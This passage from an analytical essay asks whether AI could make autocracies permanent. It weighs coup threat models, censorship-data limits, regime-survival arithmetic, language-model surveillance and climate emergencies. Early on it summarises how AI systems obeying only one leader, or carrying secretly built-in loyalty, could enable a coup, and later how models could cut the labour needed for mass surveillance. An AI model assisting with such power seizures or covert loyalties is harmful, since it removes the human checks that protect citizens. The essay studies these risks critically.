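**Police and soldiers might refuse orders.** Few rulers can hold power if their own forces turn against them. Madagascar's president fled after an elite army unit joined the protesters. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let a huge demonstration pass without firing on it, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government can't harm the families of its police and soldiers too badly, since those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. A government that used machines instead would not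 face this constraint, because machines have no families.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in a report on AI-enabled coups that seizing power has normally required many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or warn others. A head of state or company leader could need fewer people by using AI systems that obey only them. Such a leader could also secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that other institutions use, or keep the most capable AI for themselves. The danger therefore extends to established democracies.

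So far, rulers still rely on people for violence. Iran had face recognition when millions of people took to the streets in January 2026, but according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Rulers have long used foreign fighters because they have fewer ties to the people they are told to shoot. Digital tools are also associated with more torture and imprisonment, which suggests that today's software helps the police without replacing them. The premise that machines can replace people in carrying out violence has the least support from current events, though it could become true quickly if armed robots or drones became cheap and dependable.

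Caplan thought that how long a regime lasts depends mainly on how it handles succession. New leaders need to know enough about the outside world to compete with it, but that knowledge may make them doubt the system. He therefore thought the main dangers were technology that solves this problem and a move towards world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

Human institutions drift because people die and their successors interpret the rules differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) described how AI might solve this problem. Software can be copied exactly, so a regime could store the original version of an AI system, compare later decisions with what that version would have done, and correct any drift. They concluded that institutions run by AI as capable as humans could pursue fixed goals for millions of years if no outsider was strong enough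 to interfere. Their argument is about what would be technically possible, not how likely any government is to reach that position.

In 2008, Caplan wrote on Econlib that there was a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He called the estimate a guess. It predates modern AI, so it is probably best read as a sign that he took the risk seriously.

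Kulveit and colleagues add that the rulers could lose power too. Politicians might come to rely on AI systems to draft laws, assess threats and explain what the law means, until they were approving decisions they didn't understand. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That objection would be stronger if progress were slowing, but there is no sign of that yet in the models themselves, though a war or financial crisis could still interrupt it.

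### Distorted signals and false alarms

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* rejects the idea of a perfect police state, partly because of the trade-off between arresting innocent people and missing organisers, discussed earlier for Chinese police. The article argues that better software won't remove this trade-off, partly because people adapt once they learn what the system looks for, by using new slang or leaving their phones at home. Local officials may also hide or exaggerate trouble, depending on what their superiors want to hear.

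The political scientist Eddie Yang tested the earlier objection that AI trained on censored text learns too little about what people really think, which he calls the "authoritarian data problem." In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, his experiment with Chinese censorship data found that AI became less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression. The drop was larger in a crisis, when people finally say what they think. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes these results.

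Yang also found that more data doesn't easily fix the problem, and he says the same about better algorithms and more computing power in a piece for IGCC. However, data from free countries does help the censors. This complicates Caplan's view that free countries threaten a totalitarian state by example, because they may also supply the political arguments its censorship software learns from.

China's White Paper protests of November 2022 showed how a movement can get round censorship filters. After nearly three years of lockdowns, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. On 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of COVID-19 restrictions. The protests and economic strain both contributed to this change, but the protests did not weaken the Party's hold on power, and police later detained some of the protesters.

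One good reply to this sceptical case is that a ruler may not need to predict dissent. The article accepts that AI is good at identifying people whose photographs are already on file, and a government can use it to identify the leaders of a march and arrest them the next day. If enough people expect such arrests, a second march may not happen.

Another objection is that rulers can bluff, as security agencies already do when they exaggerate what their systems can do. The article calls this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching. It argues that a bluff can fail suddenly, because people who watch officials misuse a health code, or see women in Tehran defy the dress rules in front of cameras, may stop being afraid. That is plausible, but a government can restore fear with a few well-publicised arrests.

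The most serious reply is that false alarms could become less dangerous for rulers. Arresting innocent people is dangerous today because their angry relatives can strike, riot or persuade soldiers to change sides. If AI had replaced the workers and soldiers, that anger would matter much less. The trade-off between false alarms and misses would remain, but the ruler could accept more false alarms. The article's argument therefore holds up well for today's governments, which need their people, but is weak for the future government that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

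### How long autocracies last

There is little direct evidence on how digital tools affect how long regimes last. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships using more digital repression tended to last longer, but the effect was small and not statistically significant. They warn that their data cover a short period. Even a stronger result would be only weak evidence that digital repression prolongs regimes, because stable dictatorships have more time and money to build the tools.

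By a rough calculation, the autocracies in today's evidence are far from permanent. In the African data discussed earlier, an autocracy had a 3.6 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year. At that rate, half would do so within about 19 years. To have an even chance of lasting a century, a regime would need to cut that yearly chance to about 0.7 per cent, roughly a fifth of the African figure. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need to cut it to about 0.07 per cent, or a fiftieth.

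Suppose police AI cut the yearly risk by a quarter, the same proportion by which it reduced the effect of weather on unrest in China. The risk would fall from 3.6 to 2.7 per cent, and the average wait for democracy would grow from about 28 to 37 years. Nine more years of dictatorship is a terrible thing for those who live through it, but it isn't permanence. (The calculation is also generous to the technology, because it treats all of the risk as coming from protest.)

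Movements have succeeded against very dense surveillance, most clearly in East Germany, where the Stasi had informants throughout society and the state still collapsed within months. The economist Timur Kuran's idea of "preference falsification" helps explain why. People who hate a government pretend to support it because everyone else seems to, so the government looks secure until a few large protests show people how many others agree with them. Surveillance can also hide this danger from the ruler.

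East Germany is only partly reassuring, however. Olvera notes that the Stasi's human monitoring was pervasive enough to keep collective dissent from becoming established for decades. The regime lasted about 40 years and fell after the Soviet Union stopped supporting its allies. Research on successful movements is also biased, because no one can study a movement that the police stopped at its first meeting. The Stasi had to rely on people, some of whom had lost faith by 1989.

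### What the models of 2026 change

Older surveillance systems were much better at matching faces than at understanding what people wrote, but language models have changed that. Suppose a city has a million people who each write 50 messages a day, and a human censor can read 2,000 messages in a shift. Reading everything would take 25,000 censors. If a model reads it all and passes on one message in a thousand, 25 censors are enough, though the government still needs access to the messages.

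Models can also combine records that seem harmless separately. The American AI company Anthropic warned in 2026 that powerful AI could assemble scattered data about people's movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of anyone's life. It said that the US government can buy such records without a warrant. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes profiles in China that estimate a person's "political risk" before that person has done anything in public. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) predicted a shift in this direction, using a mathematical model in which better technology leads autocrats to rely more on stopping protests before they form.

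Automated reading also weakens the argument about false alarms. In the earlier example, software picked out 90 of a city's 100 protest organisers but also flagged about 10,000 innocent people. Suppose a language model then reads everything those people have written, clears 98 per cent of the innocent and keeps 80 of the organisers. The list shrinks to about 280 people, few enough for police to investigate by hand, and more than a quarter of them are organisers.

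Real systems would probably do worse. Both steps rely on what people write, so they may miss a careful organiser and flag someone who makes angry jokes. Law reports that human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases and that people keep inventing puns and coded phrases. He also says that posts from Western platforms are only partly useful for training, because political talk inside China is so different. But Yang's results date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may be better at working out an unfamiliar phrase from its context, though they still can't read conversations held in person.

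Officials may be easier to monitor than dissidents, because ministries run on emails, reports and minutes, while a dissident can avoid writing things down. A leader who could have AI read all of those documents every day might notice a plot or a disloyal general early. I expect this to strengthen rulers against their own governments more than earlier technology did, although there is little direct evidence yet.

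Companies can now also refuse to help with surveillance. In January 2026 the US Department of War asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, Anthropic kept terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively banned its model Claude from the defence industry, and Anthropic sued. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon did not explicitly rule out the use of bought data. One company's refusal therefore has limited effect when a government can turn to a competitor or run an open model itself.

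### What climate adds

Climate stress could change when a government acquires these systems, and the timing matters more if surveillance makes regimes permanent. Suppose a flood leads an autocracy to buy a system three years earlier than planned. With the same figures as before, the regime's chance of surviving those three years rises from 89.6 to 92.1 per cent. If the system instead made regimes permanent from the day of purchase, buying early would save the roughly one in ten that would otherwise have fallen during those three years.

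On average, the effect is much smaller. In the earlier example, climate stress raised the yearly chance of a first purchase by 1 per cent, which brought the purchase forward by about five weeks. Even if every system made its regime permanent, those five weeks would preserve only about one regime in 290. The case for expecting lock-in therefore rests mostly on AI, and climate adds a serious risk only in the few countries where a disaster comes at a critical moment.

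A drought can also give people a rare chance to change their government. By the African estimate, a drought that cut income by 3 per cent would raise an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy by about four percentage points, more than double the usual rate. The estimate is imprecise, but if it is roughly right, surveillance that stops people from protesting in such a year harms them more than it would in an ordinary year. Climate-exposed populations could lose these chances even if climate stress never led their governments to buy surveillance technology.

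Emergency powers are the other concern, as Trujillo's four years of martial law after a hurricane showed. The COVID-19 pandemic is a broader test, because almost every government faced an emergency at the same time. Freedom House counted 91 countries with new or tighter restrictions on the media.

*Internet Control and Disinformation Across Regime Types* (Kneuer, Schünemann and Bahms, 2024) compares internet controls before the pandemic, during 2020 and 2021, and in the two years afterwards. Every type of government, including democracies, used such controls during the pandemic. Democracies kept some of them afterwards, while autocracies did not strengthen all of theirs. Full democracies were the only group in which government disinformation increased after the pandemic.

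Some emergency measures persist, but the pandemic didn't tighten control everywhere. Kneuer and colleagues had no comparison group of countries without a pandemic, so some of the measures that remained might have appeared anyway. They also studied censorship, content removal and shutdowns, which a government can reverse in a day, while cameras and identity databases are harder to give up.

The Henan health codes show that officials can also misuse an emergency system during the emergency itself. Local officials could misuse registers of flood victims or drought relief in the same way, by threatening to cut off aid to families that protest. Droughts and floods may also recur more often than pandemics, and a government that faces one every few years would always have a recent emergency to justify keeping the system.
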